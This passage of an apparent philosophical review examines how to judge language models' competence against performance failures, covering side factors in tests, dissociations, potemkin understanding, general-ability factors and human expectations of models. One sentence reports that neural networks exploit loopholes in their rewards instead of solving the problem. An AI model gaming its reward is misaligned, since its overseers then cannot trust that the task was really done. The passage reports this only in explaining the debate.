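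A student can pass an exam by cheating or fail it from anxiety, so the result doesn't always show whether the student has the ability being tested. Machines have often passed tests without the ability. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, which appeared less often in pictures of harmless growths. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe a test of whether a reader can keep track of a character's false belief. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on the standard stories, but much worse when another researcher made small changes to them. Millière and Buckner add that sceptics usually apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance only to such successes, although it can equally explain why a system fails at something it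 has the ability to do.

### Fair tests for different minds

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends testing machines as psychologists test infants and chimpanzees, by removing obstacles unrelated to the ability and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn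 language.

Similar adjustments have changed how researchers interpret some errors by image classifiers. One network labelled a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle, but it had to choose from a fixed list with no label for a meaningless pattern. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same list, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. In another experiment, people could recognise an object in a shrinking patch of a photograph until the patch reached a critical size, then suddenly failed, while networks got worse gradually. The researchers concluded that human and machine vision differ fundamentally, but they had chosen the patches by testing people. When another group chose patches by testing networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

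One difference between people and networks remained after such checks. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and even pigeons and insects manage similar tasks. Firestone therefore compares these networks with Nim. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that networks may be able to do a visual reasoning task without the feedback connections that other researchers had thought necessary. A failure that remains after fair testing is therefore evidence about the networks and training tried so far, and may not hold for others.

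### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases that lead people to underrate language models. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, without checking whether something else caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a successful method because it is unlike ours. They summarise the second bias in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds", a strong form of the sceptic's premise that a different mechanism makes a different kind of cognition.

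The second bias is expecting a program to fail merely because it doesn't work as a person does. Someone can avoid this bias and still treat a program's mechanism as evidence about its competence, as with the falling-objects program that works from a table.

A task can introduce side factors by demanding something besides the ability in question. Whether such a demand is trivial depends on the system. For example, holding a pencil is trivial for most adults but not for a toddler who can count. According to Millière and Rathkopf, we need to ask whether a failure comes from the parts that explain the system's successes or from other parts.

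### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Researchers can use a language model's next-token probabilities to calculate the probability it assigns to a whole sentence. They can then test its grammar by checking whether "Every child has studied" gets a higher probability than "Every child have studied". They can also show the model both sentences and ask it directly which is better English.

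In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested six models, including versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both by asking them questions and by reading the probabilities they assigned to text. Reading the probabilities generally gave scores that were as good or better. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's bad answers to such questions don't prove that it lacks the grammatical rule. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank reached a similar conclusion in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They argued that asking for a judgment about a sentence adds an extra demand, because a system could be sensitive to grammar without being able to report on it.

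Probability is an imperfect measure of grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that people recognise some sentences as correct but unlikely, such as those with several nested clauses, and others as wrong but likely, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." Comparing two sentences that differ in one word removes most other influences on probability, but a common mistake can still be more probable than the correct form. So a model could score badly because it has learned what people write, including their mistakes.

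The models in these experiments are now far behind the leading ones, and outsiders often can't see the probabilities that commercial models assign. OpenAI removed most of this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. To estimate the best that language models can do, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 directly which of two sentences was grammatical. That makes sense only if answering the question adds little difficulty for a model that strong.

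### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man holds are red", one clause sits inside another, and each verb has to agree with its own noun. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 gave a higher probability to the correct form of each verb. The largest was almost perfect on such sentences. The researchers then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When a singular noun such as "man" stood between two plural ones, all the models did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually favouring the plural form, such as "hold". In an earlier study in Italian, people also found the inner verb harder, but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that these models were poor at processing recursive structure.

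Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the bare sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples before each test sentence, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. Lampinen also noted that people had started out near chance on the hardest sentences, according to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

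The examples may have taught the models the ability instead of revealing it. A handful of sentences is far too few to teach English agreement from nothing, but it might be enough to teach a trick, such as matching the inner verb to the second noun. The models' success on deeper nesting makes a trick less likely, because the nouns and verbs are in different positions from those in the examples. If training discredits the models' results, it also discredits the people's. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) makes the same complaint about Lakretz's test and reports that both models it tested improved significantly after eight examples.

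### A scrambled alphabet

In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles and on several other kinds of analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell objected in 2024 that the models might rely on familiarity with the alphabet, so they scrambled its order. For example, if an alphabet begins D, R, K, T, B, M, A, H, S, F and DRK becomes DRB, then MAH becomes MAF. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

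Webb and colleagues answered that the scrambled puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models couldn't do reliably without running code. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. On this view, the models' mistakes came from miscounting rather than from failing to recognize the analogy.

It is hard to say who is right, because the rule itself, "move two places along", involves counting. Counting is part of the ability if reasoning by analogy includes applying the rule, but a side factor if it only means noticing the rule. Looking inside the models could show which step went wrong. An easier test would be to print a number beside each letter so that the model doesn't have to count. The strongest models of late 2026 write and run programs and can list the positions as they reason, so counting would be a much less plausible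 explanation if one of them failed.

### Limits on computation and competing procedures

Some side factors would affect the system on almost any task. One is how much computation a model can do before it has to answer. A student may get a sum wrong in their head but right with pen and paper, and a language model may similarly fail when it has to answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment with a model that doesn't write out any reasoning but can repeat its internal processing more times before answering. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". With the same weights and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

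*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* denies that language models have a distinction between competence and performance like ours. It argues that people who struggle with a nested sentence do better with more time or a better memory, but that nothing in the design of these models suggests more time would change how they handle one. A later paper, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025), suggests that it does. It tested models on sentences with up to six levels of nesting. On the hardest questions about the deepest sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18.0% when it answered directly and 58.8% when it could write out its reasoning first. But on some easier questions about simple sentences, its score fell from 95.0% to 82.5%, and the written reasoning showed models abandoning correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates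 from early 2025, so its remaining errors are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

The other general factor is interference between procedures. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. Something similar happened in the small networks that learned modular addition. Even after a network had formed a general circuit for adding, it still gave wrong answers to new sums until further training removed the earlier memorised answers that were interfering.

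Someone could excuse any failure by blaming side factors. Millière and Buckner warn that psychologists have sometimes protected theories of human competence by blaming limits of memory or attention without independent evidence for them. Such an excuse is worth accepting only if someone names the factor and shows that removing it restores the ability, as Lampinen did by providing examples. When researchers removed an obstacle for Nim, the failure remained.

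### Inflated pictures of people

Critics of machines often compare them with an idealised person. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, calls this anthropofabulation, which means measuring nonhumans against an exaggerated view of what humans can do. A common criticism is that neural networks need enormous numbers of examples while a child can learn from one. Buckner replies that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees far more than one example. Human vision handles about ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner puts the fair count in the tens of thousands. One is clearly too few, but Buckner's figure seems generous, since thousands of nearly identical views can't teach as much as thousands of different photographs.

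Critics also fault networks for two failings that people share. The first is being unable to explain their decisions. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one option, the experimenter distracts them and hands them a different one, and most then readily explain why they chose the one they were handed. The second is exploiting loopholes in their rewards instead of solving the problem. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned them a little experience. People expect the designers to fix the game and don't conclude that the players lack real intelligence.

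Buckner sets language aside, but the point applies to it too. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers on their nested sentences. On the sentences that made sense, people got 83% of answers right with one nested clause, 67% with two, 39% with three and 72% with four. Only three people saw each sentence, so the figures are too rough to show a trend, but accuracy was well below perfect. If we excuse people because of their limited memory, we should be willing to excuse a model when there is equally good evidence that something other than a missing ability caused the failure.

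Buckner's argument removes only some of the alleged differences between networks and humans, and Buckner doesn't claim to have shown that networks think as we do. The argument leaves open whether networks can combine ideas in new ways or tell causes from correlations.

### The only example we are sure of

Millière and Rathkopf anticipate the objection that the human case is the only sensible standard, because people are the only beings we know for certain think with language, and language models learned from text that people wrote.

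Millière and Rathkopf argue that human cognition is the right place to start but shouldn't decide the outcome. Researchers can use a human ability as what Boyle calls an investigative kind, a provisional idea of what to look for, without requiring a model to match it in every respect. As they find out how models work, they can revise their descriptions of the abilities, and the new descriptions will suggest new experiments. Millière and Rathkopf think this might eventually produce categories designed to explain the strengths and weaknesses of machines, with little resemblance to the human ones.

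The reply explains why someone can begin with people and still reach fair conclusions about machines. But if the categories change too much, we can no longer use them to answer the original question. If someone asks whether a model reasons by analogy, telling them that it has some newly defined ability doesn't answer the question, however well that ability predicts the model's behaviour. The revised category must still cover the familiar human cases, as Boyle's broader categories do.

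### General over what range?

Millière and Rathkopf propose judging competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are, rather than by how much the system resembles people. They therefore accept an unfamiliar method of adding as competence, but not a table of memorised sums.

A system can look general, though, when the tests vary only one thing. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a small model that learned to classify expressions of up to 12 symbols and was then 100% accurate on sequences of 1,000. A tester who varied only the length would have concluded that it had mastered the grammar. But it failed on purely nested expressions with two or more levels. When the researchers trained the same design on many more nested expressions, it could handle ten levels but did worse on long sequences.

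Shortcuts can also work in many ordinary cases. A model that knows what dogs and cats usually do can answer many questions about "The cat that the dog chased meowed" without working out its structure. Madhusudan and colleagues wrote sentences with the same structure but unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered directly on the most deeply nested sentences, it got 80.9% of the easy questions right for likely events and only 43.0% for unlikely ones. When it could reason first, the scores were 94.6% and 91.9%. Its direct answers seem to have relied heavily on what usually happens, while its written reasoning followed the structure much more closely. But the unlikely sentences also contain unfamiliar combinations of words, which may make them harder for other reasons. The scrambled alphabet had the same drawback, because the change that ruled out familiarity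 also added counting.

Someone also has to choose the range of cases that a test of generality covers. For addition, mathematics determines the range and the right answers, whoever is adding. For English grammar, the standard comes from English speakers, so people are part of the test, but only to determine which answers are correct, and a model can give those answers by any method. For understanding, there is no agreed range. Requiring unlimited generality would be a mistake, because no person can follow six levels of nesting unaided or add arbitrarily long numbers in their head.

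A claim that a model is competent should therefore specify the range of cases it covers and the conditions, such as whether the model can write out its reasoning. Knowing the mechanism helps in choosing which cases to test. Someone who discovered that a model matches nouns with verbs according to what usually happens would know to test it on unusual events, such as a mailman seating a waiter.

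## Uneven abilities and dissociations

A model can handle some cases well and fail on others that seem to require the same ability. In one example from 2025, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is present without another that is expected to go with it. Sceptics often take such gaps as a sign that the model never had the human ability. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have argued from dissociations for much longer and have had to work out how much a gap can prove.

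### A patient who kept his skills

Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to stop his life-threatening epileptic seizures. According to Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), H.M. permanently lost the ability to form new declarative memories, those of facts and events. He kept his procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, and could still learn new skills. He could also read and write and remember much of his childhood, and his IQ, if anything, rose.

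H.M.'s case alone doesn't prove that memory for facts and memory for skills are separate. Facts might simply be harder to store, so damage to a single memory system would affect them first. Similarly, a sprained ankle can prevent running but not walking, though both use the same legs. Neuropsychologists therefore look for patients with the opposite pattern, and the two patterns together are called a double dissociation. In a 1996 experiment by Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire, patients with Parkinson's disease failed to learn, by trial and error, to predict the weather from patterns on cards, but they remembered the training session well. Patients with amnesia learned the task but remembered little about the session.

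Craver sets out the argument from such cases:

1. Declarative and procedural memory can break down independently.
2. If two abilities can break down independently, different mechanisms produce them.
3. So different mechanisms produce declarative and procedural memory.
4. Each instance of a natural kind has only one mechanism. If there are two, there are really two kinds.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are different kinds.

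Even when two abilities break down independently, they may still share a mechanism. According to Craver, David Plaut argued in 1995 that damage can independently disrupt two categories of memory that share a single neural network. Language models are neural networks, so the same caution applies when two of their scores diverge, as the scores for the two kinds of interference did.

### When a kind should split

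Craver's main concern is the principle that one kind can't have two mechanisms in the same individual. This is separate from multiple realization, which compares different creatures. The principle is too strong, because either of a person's kidneys can fail while the other keeps working, but we don't say that people have two kinds of blood filtering. Craver infers that, besides having separate mechanisms, two abilities must differ in what triggers them, what they do or how they arose before we count them as different kinds. Declarative and procedural memory meet this condition. People acquire facts by encountering them and skills by practising, and even sea slugs have procedural memory.

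The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used the same form of argument to conclude that the self is an illusion and that no single thing in the brain corresponds to it. One of his cases was D.F., who could not recognise shapes by sight after carbon monoxide poisoning but could still put a letter through a slot without error. Healthy people show a milder version of this dissociation. A poker chip looks larger when small circles surround it, but people who reach for it still open their fingers to the right width.

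Craver thinks the evidence here is as good as the evidence about memory, but that the conclusion doesn't follow. A mouse also contains many separate mechanisms, and biologists didn't give up the category of mice when they discovered this. Mice and selves are bundles of many capacities. Remembering, by contrast, is an activity that only some parts of the brain help to explain, so finding two separate sets of parts is a reason to split remembering into two kinds.

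If general intelligence is a bundle, as the self is, a model that lacks one part may still have the rest, just as H.M. kept his self when he lost the ability to form new memories. A dissociation is therefore better evidence about a single activity, such as applying a concept, than about general intelligence. Even then, it shows only that the model has two abilities where we expected one. To conclude that either differs in kind from its human counterpart, the sceptic also needs the premise that the two are a single ability in people.

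### Command of language and use of language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank et al., 2023) reviews two kinds of evidence that language and thought are separable in people. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. In brain scans, the areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code.

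Mahowald and colleagues distinguished two kinds of competence with language. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as knowing to write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge and social skill. They warned against inferring that a fluent system must be good at thinking, or that a system that thinks badly must be a poor model of language. They judged that models up to GPT-4 had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence, and that learning to predict the next word would not necessarily close the gap.

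That judgement is out of date. Developers have since added training aimed at reasoning, and the strongest models of late 2026 prove open conjectures, which takes more than fluency. Even when models wrote much better than they reasoned, this gave little support to the idea that their language is a different kind of thing from ours. Some patients can think but not speak, and earlier models could write but hardly think. Both cases are evidence that language and thought are separable in general. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that even in people the separation may be less deep than it looks, because separate mechanisms in the adult brain don't show that language and thought develop separately.

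Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division inside five models. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they found a circuit that could do the task on its own. In the brain, one network handles all the formal side of language, but in the models, the circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with one another or with those for functional tasks. When tested on the other tasks, though, the circuits for formal tasks did better on formal tasks than on functional ones. So the models had something like a division between language and thought, but no single language network. Models have since become much better at reasoning, and no one has shown that they needed a brain-like division to do so.

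### Right definitions, wrong examples

A gap between defining a concept and using it is harder to dismiss, because we expect the two to go together. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with why exams work for people. Someone could misunderstand what a haiku is in endless ways, but people do so in only a few, such as thinking that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have.

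Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation *f* labels each piece as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of pieces *S* such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it on everything in *X*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on *S* but not on the rest of *X*. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can pass an exam designed for people without understanding the concepts it tests.

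Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fit the concept, to write an example that met certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They misjudged about 27% of the examples, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

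A model might fail because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. On a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (no better than guessing), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.04. Since DeepSeek-R1 still got 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong, inconsistency can't explain most of its failures.

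In an automatic version of the test, a model answers a question, invents related ones, answers those and then grades its own answers. The grades disagreed with the answers about 31 times in 100, or 0.62 on the same kind of scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a wrong grade may be only a slip. In one of their examples, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer as wrong. If a person did that, we wouldn't conclude that they had no idea what a third cousin is.

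The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Its claim about people rests on examples of errors that, according to the paper, nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for a verse that doesn't rhyme, but much less so for the examples of psychological bias, which were 40 posts from a Reddit forum, labelled by behavioural scientists. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with an expert about whether a given post commits it. We would need their error rates to know how unusual the models' are.

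### The profile in late 2026

The models in that study are old, but the leading models are still uneven. On the hardest tests with checkable answers, they score close to the maximum. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by September models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Chandra and colleagues (October 2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day.

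The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and audio production. Human judges compare an agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all the physics problems, failed on about four in five freelance projects.

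The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A follow-up, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks overstate ability partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models for the test. Real work also requires a model to find out for itself what it needs to know.

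### One general factor, or several

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. They also find narrower groups of abilities, such as acquired knowledge and reasoning with new material. If models' abilities had the same structure, models should be weak in roughly the same areas as people.

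Several studies have looked for this structure by treating models like people taking a battery of tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac expected to find the human groups of abilities but, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found one general factor and one that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used fewer models but followed the general factor over time. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used psychologists' own tasks instead of AI benchmarks.

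| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that the main factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

The studies used different statistical methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A strong general factor is compatible with the uneven profile because the factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model were good at mathematics and bad at animation, and newer models were somewhat better at both, the general factor would be very strong and every model would still be uneven.

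The general factor may also reflect how companies develop models more than how the models work. Newer models tend to be bigger and better at everything. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the main factor was closely related to the number of parameters (*r* = 0.80), and its share fell from 39% to 27% after they removed the effect of size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives all the scores, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. It finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker factor that mostly distinguishes Claude models, which were good at operating computers but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks, the general factor's share fell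 from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after the first reasoning models. The later group had only four models, so the fall could be due to chance.

Hou and colleagues tested the narrower groups by sorting their 13 tasks as psychologists do, into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own thinking). If these groups also existed in models, a model's score on one working-memory task should help predict its score on another, but it hardly did. Of all the ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% predicted scores at least as well as the psychologists' groups. In simulations with groups as distinct as those found in people, random groupings rarely did so well. But a direct comparison with 345 people on five of the tasks was inconclusive. Scores on tasks from the same group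 were more strongly correlated in people than in models, though the difference could have been due to chance.

Haznitrama and colleagues asked instead whether models and people find the same versions of a test hard. Across versions of three classic tests, the median agreement between one person and another was 0.79, though the sample was only 11 people. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with people about as well, at 0.79 and 0.72, but the other eight models showed no agreement or the opposite pattern. In one test, searching boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked. Several models had a full record of their moves and still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, but trouble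 reading the pictures would explain that improvement at least as well.

### Uneven by whose standard?

An ability profile looks uneven only in comparison with another one. The 240 freelance projects cover 23 fields, and 358 freelancers supplied them. A professional illustrator asked to do all of them would probably fail on far more than Claude Fable 5.2 did. Nearly everyone who can plan a project at Epoch would score zero on FrontierMath. We don't call people uneven for this because we are used to their profile and have organised work into jobs that fit it.

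Gaps can also close over time. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, though some of the rise up to July came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work. A dissociation that disappears in the next version of a model can't have been a consequence of being a neural network. But not every gap narrows as models get larger. Hou and colleagues asked models to say whether each letter in a series matched the one two places before. People wrongly reported a match for 7% of ordinary non-matching letters, and the models did so for 33%. This gap was no smaller in the nine largest models, while the gap in naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour shrank from 32 percentage points to about 4.

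Some gaps come from the test, which can hide competence. For example, models failed false-belief stories when a bag in the story was made transparent, but according to Keller and Eisenmann, many of these errors disappeared once researchers spelled out that people can see into such a bag. Hou and colleagues found that 37 of 54 models always made the same bet about whether their answers were right, even when they were usually right. When the researchers changed which letter stood for which bet, most of the models that they could retest kept choosing the same letter, so the bets were a poor measure of confidence.

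People can also have one ability without another that seems to belong with it, sometimes in the same pattern as a model. When Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were, the models' reports barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.71 for people. But the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers distinguished right from wrong about as well as people's reports did. This is a little like D.F., who could shape her hand to fit objects whose shapes she couldn't report, and we don't conclude that her reaching is of a different kind from everyone else's.

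### A dissociation that would count

A dissociation withstands these replies only if it involves two abilities that go together in people, as measured on the same tasks. It must also remain when the tester removes side factors, and recur in models from different developers as those models improve. The gap between mathematics and freelance work fails the first condition because those abilities don't go together in people. The gap between defining a concept and using it is a better candidate, though nobody has yet measured it properly in people. But people are usually better at using a concept than defining it, as when English speakers use "the" correctly but can rarely state the rule. A learner that has read millions of definitions might well be better at defining concepts than using them.

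How the gap closes would be more informative than whether it does. If training a model to apply the concept of a slant rhyme also made it better at applying other concepts, its definitions and its uses would be connected, as they seem to be in a student who comes to see what a definition is for. If each concept needed its own training, that would support Epoch AI's contingent explanation, and we could infer little from a correct definition about what else the model could do. Researchers could check this by disabling the parts of the network that produce a definition to see whether the model can still use the concept, and then doing the reverse. Given Plaut's warning, even a clean result in both directions would need support from evidence about how the parts work.

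If a dissociation of this sort lasted, we could not infer that a model can use a concept from the fact that it can explain it, as we do with people. A teacher who relies on that inference with pupils would have to test a model on both abilities. It would not follow that the model's correct uses of the concept are different in kind from a pupil's. When a pupil can recite a definition but not apply it, we usually say that the pupil has only partly understood.

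## Whether human psychology predicts AI behaviour

A teacher who sees that a pupil can explain a rhyme scheme expects the pupil to be able to write lines that follow it. If human and machine abilities belong to one projectible kind, inferences like this should hold for models too. Psychologists' knowledge of people should help us predict models, and we should be able to learn something about people from experiments on models. Researchers have tested both predictions.

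### What people expect of a model

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to get one question right, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, but the changes they did make were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, learned to predict them.

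The researchers then used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to score eight models on how well they fitted those beliefs. For each question, the score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the probability that people give to a correct answer, and α sets how much the wrong answers count. The researchers divided the total by its highest possible value. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst, 0.379. More capable models can therefore mislead cautious users more.

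The gap between models at α = 99 is small, though. The top score was 0.392, from Alpaca, a much weaker model. Nearly all of the score at that setting comes from questions the model got wrong, so these scores imply that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The result is better evidence that people's expectations fitted none of the models than that they fitted GPT-4 worst. Participants were also judging an unnamed model, and their beliefs about the scored questions were only estimates from BERT.

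Some of the failures would be very strange in a person. Llama-2 70B correctly identified a footballer's position after several players had swapped, then got a nearly identical problem wrong. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to pick out the clearly immoral act when one character stabbed someone and another took away their son's games. People who saw the model's correct answer in each pair had become more confident that it would get the other question right.

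Other studies found similar habits. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) showed that people assume that the questions people find hard are also hard for a model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. The models in all these studies are old, and those of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on such questions. But the habit would still mislead someone who saw GPT-6 Astra solve a physics problem and therefore trusted it to make an animation.

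These studies tested everyday expectations, which are cruder than the findings of psychology. Psychologists have also given models the tests they use on people.

### Giving a model a personality test

Psychologists check whether a questionnaire is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. A common measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, shows how far the answers on one scale rise and fall together. For a scale of *k* questions, it is

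*k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the answers / variance of the total score)

Suppose a scale has two questions, and the answers to each have a variance of 1. If each person gives the same answer to both, the total has a variance of 4, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0.

*MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI, a questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. Most models had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of around 0.8, about the same as people. The MMPI's scale for detecting inconsistent answers from careless people also worked on models, since those that scored above the usual human cut-off gave untrustworthy results.

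Studies of whether human psychological tests work on language models have had mixed results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports earlier studies in which an anxiety test was acceptably reliable for 6 of 12 models, and a personality test was both reliable and valid for 8 of 18. In another study, reversing the order of the answer options changed the results. The tests may work better on newer models, since *AI Psychometrics* (2026) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave more valid results than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

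Human psychology has been worse at predicting how models' answers group together. People's answers to personality questions cluster into a few broad traits, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites two studies in which these human clusters fitted models' answers poorly. The questionnaire format may partly explain this. When researchers inferred models' values from text the models wrote freely, the values largely fitted the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of human values, which places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

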